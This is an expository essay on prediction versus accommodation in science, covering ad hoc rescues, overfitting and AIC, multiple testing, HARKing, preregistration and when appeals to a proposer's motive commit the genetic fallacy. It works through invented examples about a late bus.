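Some invented figures show how a motive can be relevant to a hypothesis and then cease to be. Call a hypothesis forced if it has the hidden fault, whatever that is, and sound if it does not. Suppose that 60 per cent of the rescues proposed by a theory's partisans are forced, compared with 20 per cent of other revisions. Suppose also that 10 per cent of forced hypotheses and 50 per cent of sound ones are true, whoever proposed them.

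| | Forced (true) | Sound (true) | All true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rescues by partisans | 60 (6) | 40 (20) | 26 |
| 100 other revisions | 20 (2) | 80 (40) | 42 |

A reader who knows only who proposed a hypothesis should give it a 26 per cent chance of being true if the proposer was a partisan, and 42 per cent otherwise. At this stage it is reasonable to take the proposer's motive into account.

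Now suppose the reader inspects a hypothesis and establishes that it is sound. If a partisan proposed it, it is one of the 40 sound rescues, of which 20 are true. If someone else proposed it, it is one of the 80 other sound revisions, of which 40 are true. The chance that it is true is 50 per cent in both cases. If the reader instead finds that the hypothesis is forced, the chance is 10 per cent no matter who proposed it.

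Philosophers describe this by saying that soundness screens off motive from truth. One fact screens off another when, once we know the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the hypothesis. In symbols, P(true | sound & partisan) = P(true | sound & not partisan). The motive mattered only as evidence about soundness, which the reader now knows about directly. Dellsén describes the same effect in the accounts of Maher and Lange. On these accounts, if we already know that a random process generated a hypothesis, or that its parts are unconnected, learning that it predicted the data should not raise our confidence in it.

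The example assumes that once we know whether a hypothesis is sound, who proposed it is no further evidence of whether it is true. This could be false, because partisans may be called on mostly when a theory is already in serious trouble, and a sound repair to a failing theory may be true less often than a sound repair to a healthy one. Soundness alone would then not screen off motive. But the reader could also examine how well the theory has done elsewhere, and if that accounts for the remaining difference, soundness and track record together would screen off motive.

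### How good the inspection has to be

A real reviewer will miss some forced hypotheses. Suppose she passes every sound hypothesis and catches half of the forced ones, whoever proposed them. Then 40 sound and 30 forced rescues by partisans will pass. Of these 70 hypotheses, 23 are true, or about 33 per cent.

| Share of forced hypotheses caught | Chance of truth after passing: partisan's rescue | Chance of truth after passing: other revision |
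|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 42% |
| Half | 33% | 46% |
| Nine in ten | 45% | 49% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 4 when the reviewer catches nine in ten forced hypotheses, but it closes only when she catches them all. Rejecting sound hypotheses by mistake matters less here. If she caught every forced hypothesis but also rejected some sound ones, everything that passed would still be sound, and the author's motive would still be irrelevant.

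An inspection is therefore good enough when it would reveal whatever fault the motive is likely to have caused. A reader can count a theory's free parameters or check whether a hypothesis is independently testable. It is harder to judge whether an assumption is natural, and a reader cannot tell from the final wording how many other versions the author tried and discarded. A clever partisan may also hide a forced step better than other people do, and the reviewer would then catch fewer forced steps in partisans' rescues than the table's figures imply. White argues that prediction would keep some advantage even for someone with all the relevant evidence, because nobody can see exactly how reliable our ways of assessing evidence are.

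### What a known motive justifies

If these figures were real, a reviewer would find 60 forced rescues in 100 by partisans, compared with 20 in 100 other revisions. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the partisans' work first and more closely. But the lower figure of 26 per cent applies only before the inspection. A reviewer who checks a partisan's hypothesis thoroughly, finds nothing wrong, and still marks it down because a partisan wrote it is counting the motive twice.

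On this view, the motive for a hypothesis should also count for less when its content is easy to check. The neighbour can ring the council about Mill Street in a few minutes, so he has little reason to dwell on Anna's loyalty to the bus company. He would have more reason to if she had produced a long statistical model of the city's traffic that he could not follow.

The same discount applies to every partisan. Suppose another neighbour, who has been campaigning against the bus company, says the driver overslept. He also knew which answer he wanted. If he is as likely as Anna to force an explanation, his hypothesis deserves the same discount, and their motives give no reason to prefer either hypothesis. A critic who discounts only the hypotheses of a theory's defenders needs evidence that they force explanations more often than its opponents do.

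Predictors can also be tempted to make the data fit their hypothesis. Dellsén argues that accommodated data are, other things being equal, less likely to have been manipulated or made up to support the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis more likely to be correct. If Anna has announced that the bus will be twenty minutes late, and she is the only person timing it, she has a motive to misread her watch in her favour. If she wrote down 8:30 before she had any explanation, she had no prediction to match. Dellsén thinks that both effects can be present in one case, so an ideal scientific community would include both predictors and accommodators. This advantage of accommodation also disappears if we are already certain that nobody tampered with the data.

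Syrjänen accepts that accommodation causes real problems, but he argues that prediction has problems too, so any advantage it has is modest and limited to certain circumstances. He thinks a scientist can often offset that advantage just by accommodating more evidence. If he is right, the actual gap between partisans and others may be much smaller than in the example.

### Prediction as a guard against ad hocness

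Many philosophers who prefer predictions do so partly because they distrust ad hoc hypotheses. According to Schindler, they reason that a theorist cannot adjust a theory to fit a result that nobody knows yet, so if the theory successfully predicts the result, we can be sure that it did not account for it in an ad hoc way. If the result was already known, we often cannot tell.

Schindler points out that this reasoning fits badly with philosophers' accounts of ad hocness. On a logical account, whether a theory handles a result ad hoc does not depend on when anyone learned of the result. A theory that entails a known result without a free parameter is no more ad hoc than if it had predicted that result. On such accounts, a known result that a theory explains properly should count as much as a predicted one, and avoiding ad hocness is no reason to prefer the prediction.

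Logical accounts also imply that a successful prediction does not guarantee that a hypothesis is free of arbitrary assumptions. Someone can assume something without a theoretical reason and turn out to be right, as the theorist who guessed the value of k did.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for the claim that prediction is intrinsically better, but less serious for the view that a theory's history is evidence of a hidden fault. Such guesses are rare, so a successful prediction can still be good evidence that a theory is not ad hoc, even if ad hocness depends entirely on content.

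The argument for prediction is weaker when ad hoc hypotheses are easy to recognise. If anyone can spot one by counting its free parameters, successful prediction may still correlate with not being ad hoc, but nobody needs to rely on it as a sign. Barnes calls the view that there is only a correlation "thin" predictivism, and the view that scientists actually use prediction as a sign "tempered" predictivism. Only tempered predictivism gives anyone a reason to ask when a theorist learned of a result, and it applies best to faults that even experts find hard to see.

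## Whether history still matters once the content is known

Overfitting can be hard to see in a finished hypothesis, but statisticians can measure it. They can therefore test quantitatively whether a reader who knows what a hypothesis implies, the data and any other relevant information can ignore where the hypothesis came from.

### A line and a curve through five points

Suppose Ben records how late the bus is on five days when it takes diversions of different lengths. Each kilometre of diversion really adds two minutes, but traffic lights shift the delay by up to a minute either way. Ben fits his records with a straight line, y = a + bx, which has two adjustable coefficients, and with a degree-four polynomial, y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴, which has five, enough to pass exactly through all five points.

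| Diversion (km) | Delay (min) | Straight line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 6 (new) | 12 | 11.4 | 38 |

The polynomial fits the first five days exactly, while the line is off by up to 1.2 minutes. On a sixth day the bus takes a six-kilometre diversion and arrives 12 minutes late. The line is off by 0.6 minutes and the polynomial by 26. Polynomials often predict badly outside the range of the data, but this one also does worse than the line inside it. For a diversion of 1.5 kilometres, the delay without any disturbance would be three minutes. The line gives 3.3 and the polynomial 1.4. By matching every point exactly, the polynomial has fitted the effect of the traffic lights as well as that of distance.

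In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this. His criterion gives each model, meaning a family of equations such as all straight lines, the score

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, L is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the data according to the best-fitting member of the family, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter never worsens the fit, but it lowers the score only if it reduces −2 ln L by more than 2.

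If Ben knows that the random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute, −2 ln L is the sum of the squared misses plus a constant, which is about 9.2 for five points. The line's squared misses add up to 3.6, so its score is 4 + 3.6 + 9.2 = 16.8. The polynomial has no misses, but its score is 10 + 0 + 9.2 = 19.2. The line has the lower score, so Ben should have preferred it before the sixth day.

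The score estimates what philosophers call a model's predictive accuracy. To measure this directly, one would fit the model to one data set, take the logarithm of the probability that the fitted equation gives to a new data set from the same source, and average the result over many repetitions. Akaike showed that, for large data sets, −½AIC is on average approximately equal to this quantity. *Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models* (Maier 2013) describes AICc, a version corrected for small samples.

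### When the reader can see the equation

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use this idea to work out when prediction deserves extra credit. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. *State of the field* reports one of their examples, in which Marsha measures her desk before she says how wide it is. Like the teacher's average, her conclusion is no weaker for coming after the data.

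In Hitchcock and Sober's main example, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober think that whether Penny's theory deserves more confidence depends on what the person judging it knows.

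Suppose Penny and Annie work with Ben's records, and at first neither shows anyone her equation. Penny fitted hers to the first five days and predicted the sixth to within a minute. If she had used the polynomial, her prediction would have been off by 26 minutes, so her success is good evidence that she did not overfit. Annie reports that her equation fits all six days closely. This is no evidence either way about whether she overfitted, since a sufficiently complicated curve would fit all six days perfectly.

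Now Penny and Annie show their equations. If both have proposed the same straight line, the reader has no reason to trust Penny's copy more than Annie's. If they have used different models, he can compare the models' AIC scores, calculated from all six days. In either case, what he now knows screens off the history, because he can check for the fault that Penny's success had made unlikely.

Hitchcock and Sober take no stand on how often scientists can make such a comparison. *State of the field* argues that prediction remains useful even when they can, because AIC relies on assumptions it cannot confirm, and a successful prediction gives some assurance that they hold. The article also points out that explanatory theories have no comparable formula. Nobody can count the parameters in Anna's story about Mill Street the way they can count a polynomial's coefficients.

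### A curve with nothing left to adjust

One trick seems to defeat the criterion. Suppose Annie takes the polynomial that passes through Ben's first five points, writes in the numerical value of every coefficient, and presents the result as a single hypothesis. It now belongs to a family with one member, so it has no adjustable parameters and k = 0. Its score falls from 19.2 to 9.2, well below the line's 16.8, although it is the same curve that predicted a delay of 38 minutes.

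Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober called this the sub-family problem. The reader can see the equation and all the data, apply the formula correctly, and still prefer the wrong curve. He seems to need a historical fact as well, that Annie got the coefficients from the data.

In *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022) argue that AIC is reliable only if there is a reason, independent of the current data, for considering each model. They simulated ten million data sets of 100 points each, using a known equation plus random error. For each data set, they found the best-fitting cubic, which has four coefficients, and scored it as though it had none. On average, this overestimated the cubic's predictive accuracy by 4.0 units of log-likelihood (ln L), one for each ignored coefficient.

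They then took an equation they had fixed in advance and picked out the data sets in which it happened to lie close to the best-fitting cubic. Its score was too favourable by only 0.43 on average. They had chosen this equation because it was close to the truth, so the figure would not hold for every equation fixed in advance. But the result illustrates how two almost identical curves, with similarly good scores on the same data, can deserve different degrees of trust.

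Fatollahi and Alishahi consider the objection that the difference is "only a historical fact" and so cannot affect how good an estimate is. They answer that we judge a single estimate by how well the procedure behind it generally works. With different data, Annie would have written down a different curve and given it an equally flattering score, whereas an equation with independent grounds would have stayed the same and might have fitted badly.

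This is similar to Giere's argument about Fresnel, but a defender of a logical account has a good reply. The reader needs to know whether anything besides these data favours those particular coefficients, and this is part of his background knowledge. If a physicist later derived Annie's coefficients from an established theory, her curve's low score would be justified, even though she had copied them from the data. Fatollahi and Alishahi's own treatment of a rival criterion, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), supports this reply. In a Bayesian calculation, a single curve that nobody had any reason to single out starts with a probability of zero, and no degree of fit can raise it. AIC does not use such prior probabilities, so its users have to exclude tailored curves in some other way, and a convenient way is to ask where the coefficients came from.

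### Twenty tests

How a hypothesis was found may matter more when the search covered many candidates. Fatollahi and Alishahi show that someone who scores many models and keeps the best will tend to overrate it, even if each score is accurate on average, because the highest score is likely to have been raised by chance. The error grows with the number of models. In *Overfitting Explained*, Cohen and Jensen trace overfitting to this mistake. An algorithm picks the best of several components to add to a model, then judges it by a standard suited to a component picked at random.

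The simplest version involves significance tests. Suppose Anna wants to blame late buses on something other than the company. She takes a year of records and tests 20 factors, including rain, football matches and school holidays. By the usual standard, a result is significant if it would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time when the factor has no effect. If none of the factors has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that no result is significant is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one is significant is about 64 per cent.

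If Ben runs the same 20 tests out of curiosity, his chance of a false alarm is also 64 per cent. Anna's motive can matter only by changing how she searches. If she keeps going until she has tried 60 factors, the chance rises to 95 per cent. If she ignores factors that seem to make the bus more punctual, she rules out half of the false alarms, and her chance of finding one she can use in 20 tests is about 40 per cent. But Ben would face the same odds if he followed the same rule, perhaps because he only wants to know when to leave home early. Once the neighbour knows which tests someone ran and which results they would have reported, he doesn't need to know their motive.

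Deborah Mayo gives a more serious example in a talk, *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025). Someone whom an automated system labels a high risk for reoffending may be told that the label rests on a significant correlation between reoffending and two or three of their characteristics. The system's builder can find such a justification for almost any decision, even a random one, by searching through enough characteristics. The builder has an incentive to do this, but the search would make the justification just as worthless without that incentive.

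### Missing results and published ones

Anna's search can mislead her neighbour because he does not see all of it. Suppose she tests only one factor, rain, but tests it separately in 20 months and publishes only the one month with a significant result. Suppose also that each month has an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if rain delays buses, and a 5 per cent chance if it does not. A significant result is then 0.80/0.05, or 16, times as probable if rain matters as if it does not, so the neighbour sees evidence favouring Anna's hypothesis by 16 to 1. But a negative month is only 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, times as probable if rain matters. Together, the 20 months favour the view that rain does not matter by about 450 billion to one.

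Everyone can agree that the neighbour needs to know about this search. On a logical account, he needs to know because he had been assessing the hypothesis on a small and misleading part of the evidence, so the explanation gives history no special role.

The main disagreement is about cases where the investigator reports everything. Suppose Anna has tested 20 factors once each, published all the results, and found that only the one for football matches is significant. Some statisticians think the 19 other tests are irrelevant to the question about football. They accept the likelihood principle, which says that how data bear on a set of hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data actually obtained. On this view, what else an investigator tested, or would have done had the results been different, doesn't matter unless it changes those probabilities.

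Bayesian reasoning normally follows this principle. Suppose the neighbour initially gives football a 5 per cent chance of delaying the bus. If a real effect would produce a significant result 80 per cent of the time, his probability after Anna's result should be (0.05 × 0.80)/(0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 46 per cent. The other factors do not appear in the calculation, provided that they provide no evidence about football. For a factor that started at 50 per cent, the answer would be 94 per cent. On this view, results from wide searches deserve suspicion because people who test everything they can think of will test many implausible factors. Keynes gave a similar explanation of why the law of poets' ages was worthless.

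Mayo rejects this. She calls a test severe to the extent that a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if the hypothesis were false, and she thinks that searching through many candidates can make a test less severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example, a study that looked for correlations between many aspects of how parents had raised their infants, such as nursing and toilet training, and the children's later traits, such as nail biting. The study found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. Mayo therefore supports a rule from classical statistics against using the same trial results both to construct a hypothesis and to test it.

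Mayo does not object to every hypothesis built from data. General relativity predicted that light passing close to the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers tested this during the eclipse of 1919. Two sets of results supported the theory, but a third, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to contradict it. The astronomers discarded the third set after concluding that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Although this explanation protected the theory from contrary evidence, Mayo thinks it was legitimate because the data that led them to suspect the mirror also tested that suspicion severely. Robert Hudson has argued that there were legitimate reasons to question their conclusion about the mirror. Mayo replied that the results were doubtful enough to discard anyway.

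Hitchcock and Sober complain that Mayo uses two definitions of severity. For the teacher's average, Mayo asks whether that figure could fit the scores if it were false. For the study of infants, she asks how likely the search was to turn up some correlation. The difference matters in Anna's case. Football has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test if it has no effect, but there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 factors would pass if none has any effect. Mayo maintains that both definitions express a single idea of severity, but a critic can fairly ask why the larger probability should count against football in particular.

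The disagreement is sharper when only a plan differs. Suppose two people each toss a coin 12 times and get nine heads and three tails. One had planned to toss it 12 times, and the other had planned to stop at the third tail. If the coin is fair, the chance of at least nine heads in 12 tosses is 7.3 per cent, while the chance of needing at least 12 tosses to get three tails is 3.3 per cent. By the 5 per cent standard, only the second person has a significant result. Defenders of the likelihood principle find this absurd, because the coin landed the same way for both and the plan had no effect on it. Someone who cares about severity can answer that the plan determined what other results the experiment could have produced, and so how often it would mislead people. Even on that view, the plan for stopping matters, but whether either person wanted the coin to be biased does not.

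The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the 46 per cent probability concerns football and the 64 per cent figure concerns a way of looking for factors. The Bayesian calculation seems right for someone who wants to know about football and has a well-founded initial probability. But people often decide how plausible an idea is only after seeing the result. Once football is significant, they can easily think of crowds and closed roads and conclude that an effect was likely all along. The number of tests then gives the neighbour a reason to distrust the initial probability that Anna now claims to have had.

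### Writing the hypothesis last

In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known", to describe a common way of hiding this order of events. A researcher who does this forms a hypothesis from the results and then presents it in the paper's introduction as though it had come first. Kerr thought the practice did science considerable harm, partly because it passes off accommodation as prediction.

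Mark Rubin, another psychologist, has replied that many of the supposed harms are mistaken or unproven. He argues that readers can examine the reasoning for a hypothesis in the published paper and see whether it follows from earlier theory and evidence, no matter when the author thought of it. This applies the logical account to journals, and it is right about arguments that readers can check. But if Anna's paper mentions only football, even a careful reader can't tell whether she also tested rain in 20 different months.

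Preregistration is meant to close this gap. Before collecting or analysing data, researchers deposit a dated plan that states their hypotheses and how they will test them. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, observes that the epistemic purpose of preregistration remains unclear after more than half a century. It might work by discouraging researchers from searching, by showing readers when researchers have searched, or by giving predictions credit that accommodations lack, and only the last would need a historical account.

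A search for significant results can leave traces in the published figures. *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* describes a 2011 article in which Daryl Bem reported nine barely significant results in favour of extrasensory perception, which other researchers soon failed to reproduce. A long run of results just inside the threshold is itself suspicious, since real effects should often produce results well inside it.

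The best recent evidence on replication across the social and behavioural sciences comes from a large project that repeated earlier studies with new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 49 per cent of 164 papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant result with the same pattern. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 measures of success and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. They note that some decline is expected when researchers replicate only positive results, because chance will have exaggerated some of the originals.

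These rates do not show whether preregistration makes findings more reliable, and the evidence that it reduces practices such as undisclosed searching is mixed. Comparing preregistered studies with others would not show this either, because careful researchers may be more likely to preregister. A better test would randomly assign research teams to three groups. One would preregister, another would register nothing but publish all its data and every analysis it tried, and the third would work and publish as usual. Independent laboratories would then try to replicate the main findings from all three. The trial would need about 170 findings in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the replication rate from 49 to 64 per cent.

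If findings from the teams that published everything replicated as often as preregistered ones, the benefit would seem to come from letting readers see the whole search. If the preregistered findings replicated more often, their hypotheses might just have been more plausible to begin with. The organisers could check this by asking outside experts to rate the plausibility of every hypothesis without knowing the results or which group it came from. A historical account would gain support only if preregistered findings still replicated more often than others with the same ratings, equally strong data and equally full disclosure.

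## When an appeal to motive commits the genetic fallacy

If the neighbour learns that Anna tested rain in 20 different months and published the result for only one, he knows how her search could mislead him. He knows much less if he learns only that she wanted to clear the bus company. Yet people often reject a hypothesis because of such a motive alone, and so risk committing the genetic fallacy, which is to infer that a claim is false or unsupported merely from how someone came to hold it.

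Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave an early account of the fallacy in their 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. In a passage quoted by Ward (2010) in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, they say that a person commits it by supposing that the history of a science, an art or a social institution can "take the place of a logical analysis" of its structure. Later textbooks applied the term to beliefs of every kind. According to Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, some count only attempts to discredit a belief by its origin, while others also count attempts to support one. The wider version is more consistent. In Klement's example, a politician takes a position on gun control because a study says she will lose the election otherwise. It would be a fallacy to infer that her position is wrong, and equally a fallacy to infer that it is right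 if she had taken it despite losing campaign donations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning on the website LessWrong, explains the genetic fallacy by distinguishing the original cause of a belief from its present justification, which consists of all the evidence now known for and against it (*The Genetic Fallacy*, 2008). The usual illustration is August Kekulé's report that he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. A dream is poor evidence about molecular structure, so it gave no one who heard about the ring the next morning a reason to believe in it. But Yudkowsky points out that experiments have since established the structure so firmly that it would not matter if chemists had got the idea from random computer images or a fraudulent medium.

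A claim's origin can matter at first and stop mattering later. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) recalls that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered their own bans, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history. Who first banned smoking is irrelevant to whether it causes cancer. But Hitler disliked smoking and funded an institute that studied its dangers, so a doctor who had only that institute's findings would have had some reason for caution. That reason no longer applied once researchers in other countries had found the same link.

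A critic who tells Anna "you proposed this only to save your theory" may conclude that her hypothesis is false, that nothing supports it, that her word should count for less, or that she would have proposed it whether or not it was true. Each conclusion needs a further premise, and some of these premises are much easier to defend than others.

### "So it is false"

- Premise: Anna proposed that roadworks had closed Mill Street only to save her belief in the bus company.
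- Conclusion: Mill Street was open.

Ward examines an argument of this form about Andy, who has paranoid schizophrenia and claims that someone is closely monitoring everything he does. He makes the claim because of his illness, and a critic concludes from this that nobody is monitoring him. But people who know about the illness and worry about him may well be keeping watch, so his illness may even be a reason to think he is right.

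The critic can make the argument valid by adding the premise that whatever people propose only to save a theory is false. Ward notes that adding a premise can repair any argument about origins in this way, but that the added premise is usually false. He imagines a man who believes, solely because of a childhood head injury, that the cube root of 27 is 3. The man's belief is true, so it is a counterexample to the claim that all beliefs with such a cause are false. Pauli's neutrino is a similar counterexample to the premise about saving a theory, if Lakatos was right about why Pauli proposed it.

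A weaker premise would be that most such hypotheses are false, but Klement explains why even this is hard to establish. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but so is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, and it still gives the right answer half the time. To infer that a belief is false, one must show that it came from an "anti-reliable" process, which produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare, though he mentions teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. In 1991, Margaret Crouch considered a more serious candidate, suggesting that some feminist authors might be arguing that men often form beliefs in biased ways that usually lead to false ones. This premise does describe an anti-reliable process, but Klement reports that Crouch herself saw serious problems with it.

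Klement's eight-ball example somewhat understates Anna's chance of being wrong, because the question of what caused a delay has more than two possible answers. If 20 causes were equally likely and she picked the one that suited her, she would be wrong 19 times in 20. The critic could then fairly say that her hypothesis is probably false, but Ben would be wrong just as often if he picked a cause at random. The closure was improbable before Anna mentioned it, and her motive does not change its probability. Her proposal would count against the closure only if she were less likely to suggest it when the street was closed than when it was open, and loyalty to a bus company would hardly have that effect.

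### "So nothing supports it"

- Premise: Anna proposed the closure only to save her belief in the company.
- Conclusion: There is no good reason to think that Mill Street was closed.

This argument needs the premise that nobody has any reason to believe in the closure apart from Anna's wish. But if that is true, the hypothesis is unsupported no matter who proposed it or why, so the argument no longer depends on her motive. The critic has evidence that Anna had no other motive for proposing the hypothesis, but needs to show that there is no other reason to believe it. The word "only" makes this gap easy to miss because it can express either claim.

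"Because" is ambiguous in a similar way. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, describes believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and his ground for it. Likewise, the late bus prompted Anna's hypothesis and is some evidence for it, although it would be equally good evidence for many other obstructions.

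A critic might instead claim only that Anna is not justified in believing the hypothesis, whatever evidence other people have. This is more plausible, since many philosophers think that a belief held out of wishful thinking is unjustified even if it is true. Sigmund Freud made a criticism of this kind in *The Future of an Illusion*, which Ward discusses. Freud traced the belief that good is rewarded and evil punished, if not in this life then after death, to people's need to make their helplessness tolerable, and concluded that they are not justified in holding it. If his psychology is correct, this may be a fair criticism of believers who have no other reason, but it does not apply to someone who believes the same thing because of an argument.

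Klement identifies one kind of case in which a motive can remove the support for a claim, namely when a person uses the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. For example, before the 2004 Olympics, Klement might have felt sure that Athens would host them without remembering where he had learned this. He could reason that he doesn't form such beliefs at random, so he had probably read it in a newspaper. Some people argue similarly in ethics that many of us share certain moral intuitions because there are moral truths that we have somehow grasped.

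Anyone who argues like this makes the belief's origin part of the case for it, so a critic may answer by explaining that origin better. If upbringing explains our moral intuitions just as well, they may still be correct, but this argument for them fails. Suppose Anna says that she feels certain about Mill Street and must have seen a notice somewhere. The neighbour can reply that her loyalty to the company would explain the feeling equally well. He commits a fallacy only if he goes on to conclude that the street was open.

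### "So your word counts for less"

- Premise: Anna proposed the closure only to save her belief in the company.
- Further premise: People with such a motive are more likely than others to assert something like this when it is false, and no more likely to assert it when it is true.
- Conclusion: Anna's word is weaker evidence of the closure than the word of someone without the motive.

The argument is now good, provided that the further premise is true and nothing else makes Anna especially trustworthy. Suppose the neighbour initially gives the closure a 10 per cent chance. Ben would report seeing barriers across Mill Street 80 per cent of the time if it was closed and 2 per cent of the time if it was open, so his report raises the chance of a closure to (0.10 × 0.80)/(0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02), or about 82 per cent. If Anna is equally likely to report barriers when the street is closed,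 but would also report them 20 per cent of the time when it is open, her report raises the chance only to about 31 per cent. The neighbour should give her report less weight, but it is still evidence of a closure.

This reasoning applies to testimony, where the speaker asks people to accept something on her word. Her eyesight, honesty and wishes all affect whether she would say it if it were untrue. Someone who gives an argument instead offers premises and steps that other people can examine. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* likewise notes that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but that someone's being a liar is irrelevant to whether their argument is valid.

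However, it matters whether the hearer can check the argument. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. When it recommends a move, people who cannot work through all the possible continuations trust it because they understand how its program searches them. A grandmaster who could follow every continuation would not need to know how the program works. For most of us, a long technical argument is in practice much like testimony, because we cannot check every step even if its author has published them all.

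Real arguments also tend to contain testimony. Anna may argue validly that there were barriers across the street, that a bus cannot pass barriers, and that the bus therefore had to go round. Her reasoning is easy to check, but we may have only her word that the barriers were there. Ward thinks that criticism of origins is useful for premises like this. In his example, Jason argues that every animal living in the ocean is a fish, that dolphins live in the ocean, and that dolphins are therefore fish. Learning that Jason got his first premise from ignorant teachers is a reason to look at that premise again, although the argument is still valid.

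Ward calls this a modest use of such criticism. If a drug company pays for research that favours its own product, the results need closer scrutiny because funding sometimes influences what is published, but the source of the money does not show that they are wrong. He also insists that critics apply the method case by case, since it cannot discredit a whole tradition of inquiry. Accusations of the genetic fallacy can also be too sweeping. Ward cites a 1993 article in which Crouch offers a "limited" defence of genetic reasoning and complains that philosophers have used the label to dismiss entire approaches as well as individual arguments.

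Such a charge is also an ad hominem argument, one directed at the person who makes a claim. Textbooks generally treat these arguments as fallacies. But according to Scientific American, Douglas Walton, a philosopher who wrote several books on them, held in *Media Argumentation* that attacks on character are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when the person's character is relevant to the point at issue. Anna's loyalty is relevant to whether to believe her report of the barriers, but not to whether a bus can drive through them.

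A charge of bias can also be used to keep someone out of a discussion. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, examine attacks claiming that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view or argue in a certain way. The neighbour would be making such an attack if he told Anna that a friend of the company has no business explaining its delays. Even if her friendship gives him a reason to discount her word, it does not give him a reason to ignore her arguments, and a friend of the company may well know more about its diversions than he does.

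David Hitchcock goes further than Walton. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, he starts from Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is fairly common and characteristically deceptive, and denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy in this sense. But even if the label is unnecessary, the danger of deception seems real. In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, Yap argues that bias, particularly unconscious bias, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. The neighbour may therefore say sincerely that Anna's loyalty proves nothing about Mill Street, and still think less of her hypothesis than the evidence warrants.

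### "So you would have said it anyway"

- Premise: Anna proposed the closure only to save her belief in the company.
- Further premise: She would have been just as likely to propose it if Mill Street had been open.
- Conclusion: The fact that she proposed it is no evidence that Mill Street was closed.

If the further premise is true, the conclusion follows. In the earlier calculation, if Anna reports barriers 80 per cent of the time whether or not they are there, her report leaves the neighbour's probability at its original 10 per cent. The conclusion applies only to her report, so the late bus, the council's notice and anything else he knows count as much as they did before.

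Her motive alone does not establish the further premise. Even if she would have found some excuse for the company whatever happened, she might not have chosen this one. If she rings the council before choosing between roadworks, a burst main and a sick driver, her choice depends partly on what the council tells her. The neighbour can then learn something from her choice, even though he knew in advance that she would not blame the company.

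Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, describes a person whose choice carries no such information. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and there are signs of which one, though none is certain. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour and omits those that favour box A. A "curious inquirer" lists the signs on both boxes and only then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85 per cent chance of containing the diamond.

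Both pages favour box B. But if the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different last line, while the clever arguer would have written the same one. The arguer's last line is therefore evidence of who paid more, and it is evidence of where the diamond is only if the higher bid is. Yudkowsky argues that nothing the arguer adds above the line can change this. He means it mainly as advice about one's own thinking. Someone who hears their brakes squeal and looks for reasons why the car needs no repair may be following the rule "never repair anything expensive". Their safety depends on how good that rule is, however persuasive their reasons are.

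The story is easy to misuse against other people. The stamp on box B is real, and it is still a sign of a diamond when a hired arguer points it out. Yudkowsky warns against using his argument to dismiss whatever conclusions one dislikes. He writes that if the cleverest arguer mentions that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime.

Philosophers discuss this kind of charge as a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining it in a way that has nothing to do with whether it is true. Most people would hold different views on religion or politics if they had grown up somewhere else, and a philosopher who had studied at another university might have defended the opposite theory. If such influences were enough to discredit a belief, few beliefs would survive, possibly not even the critic's confidence in debunking arguments. A belief is also not discredited just because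 someone would have held it even if it were false. We reasonably expect the sun to rise tomorrow, and we would expect it even if, unknown to us, it were not going to.

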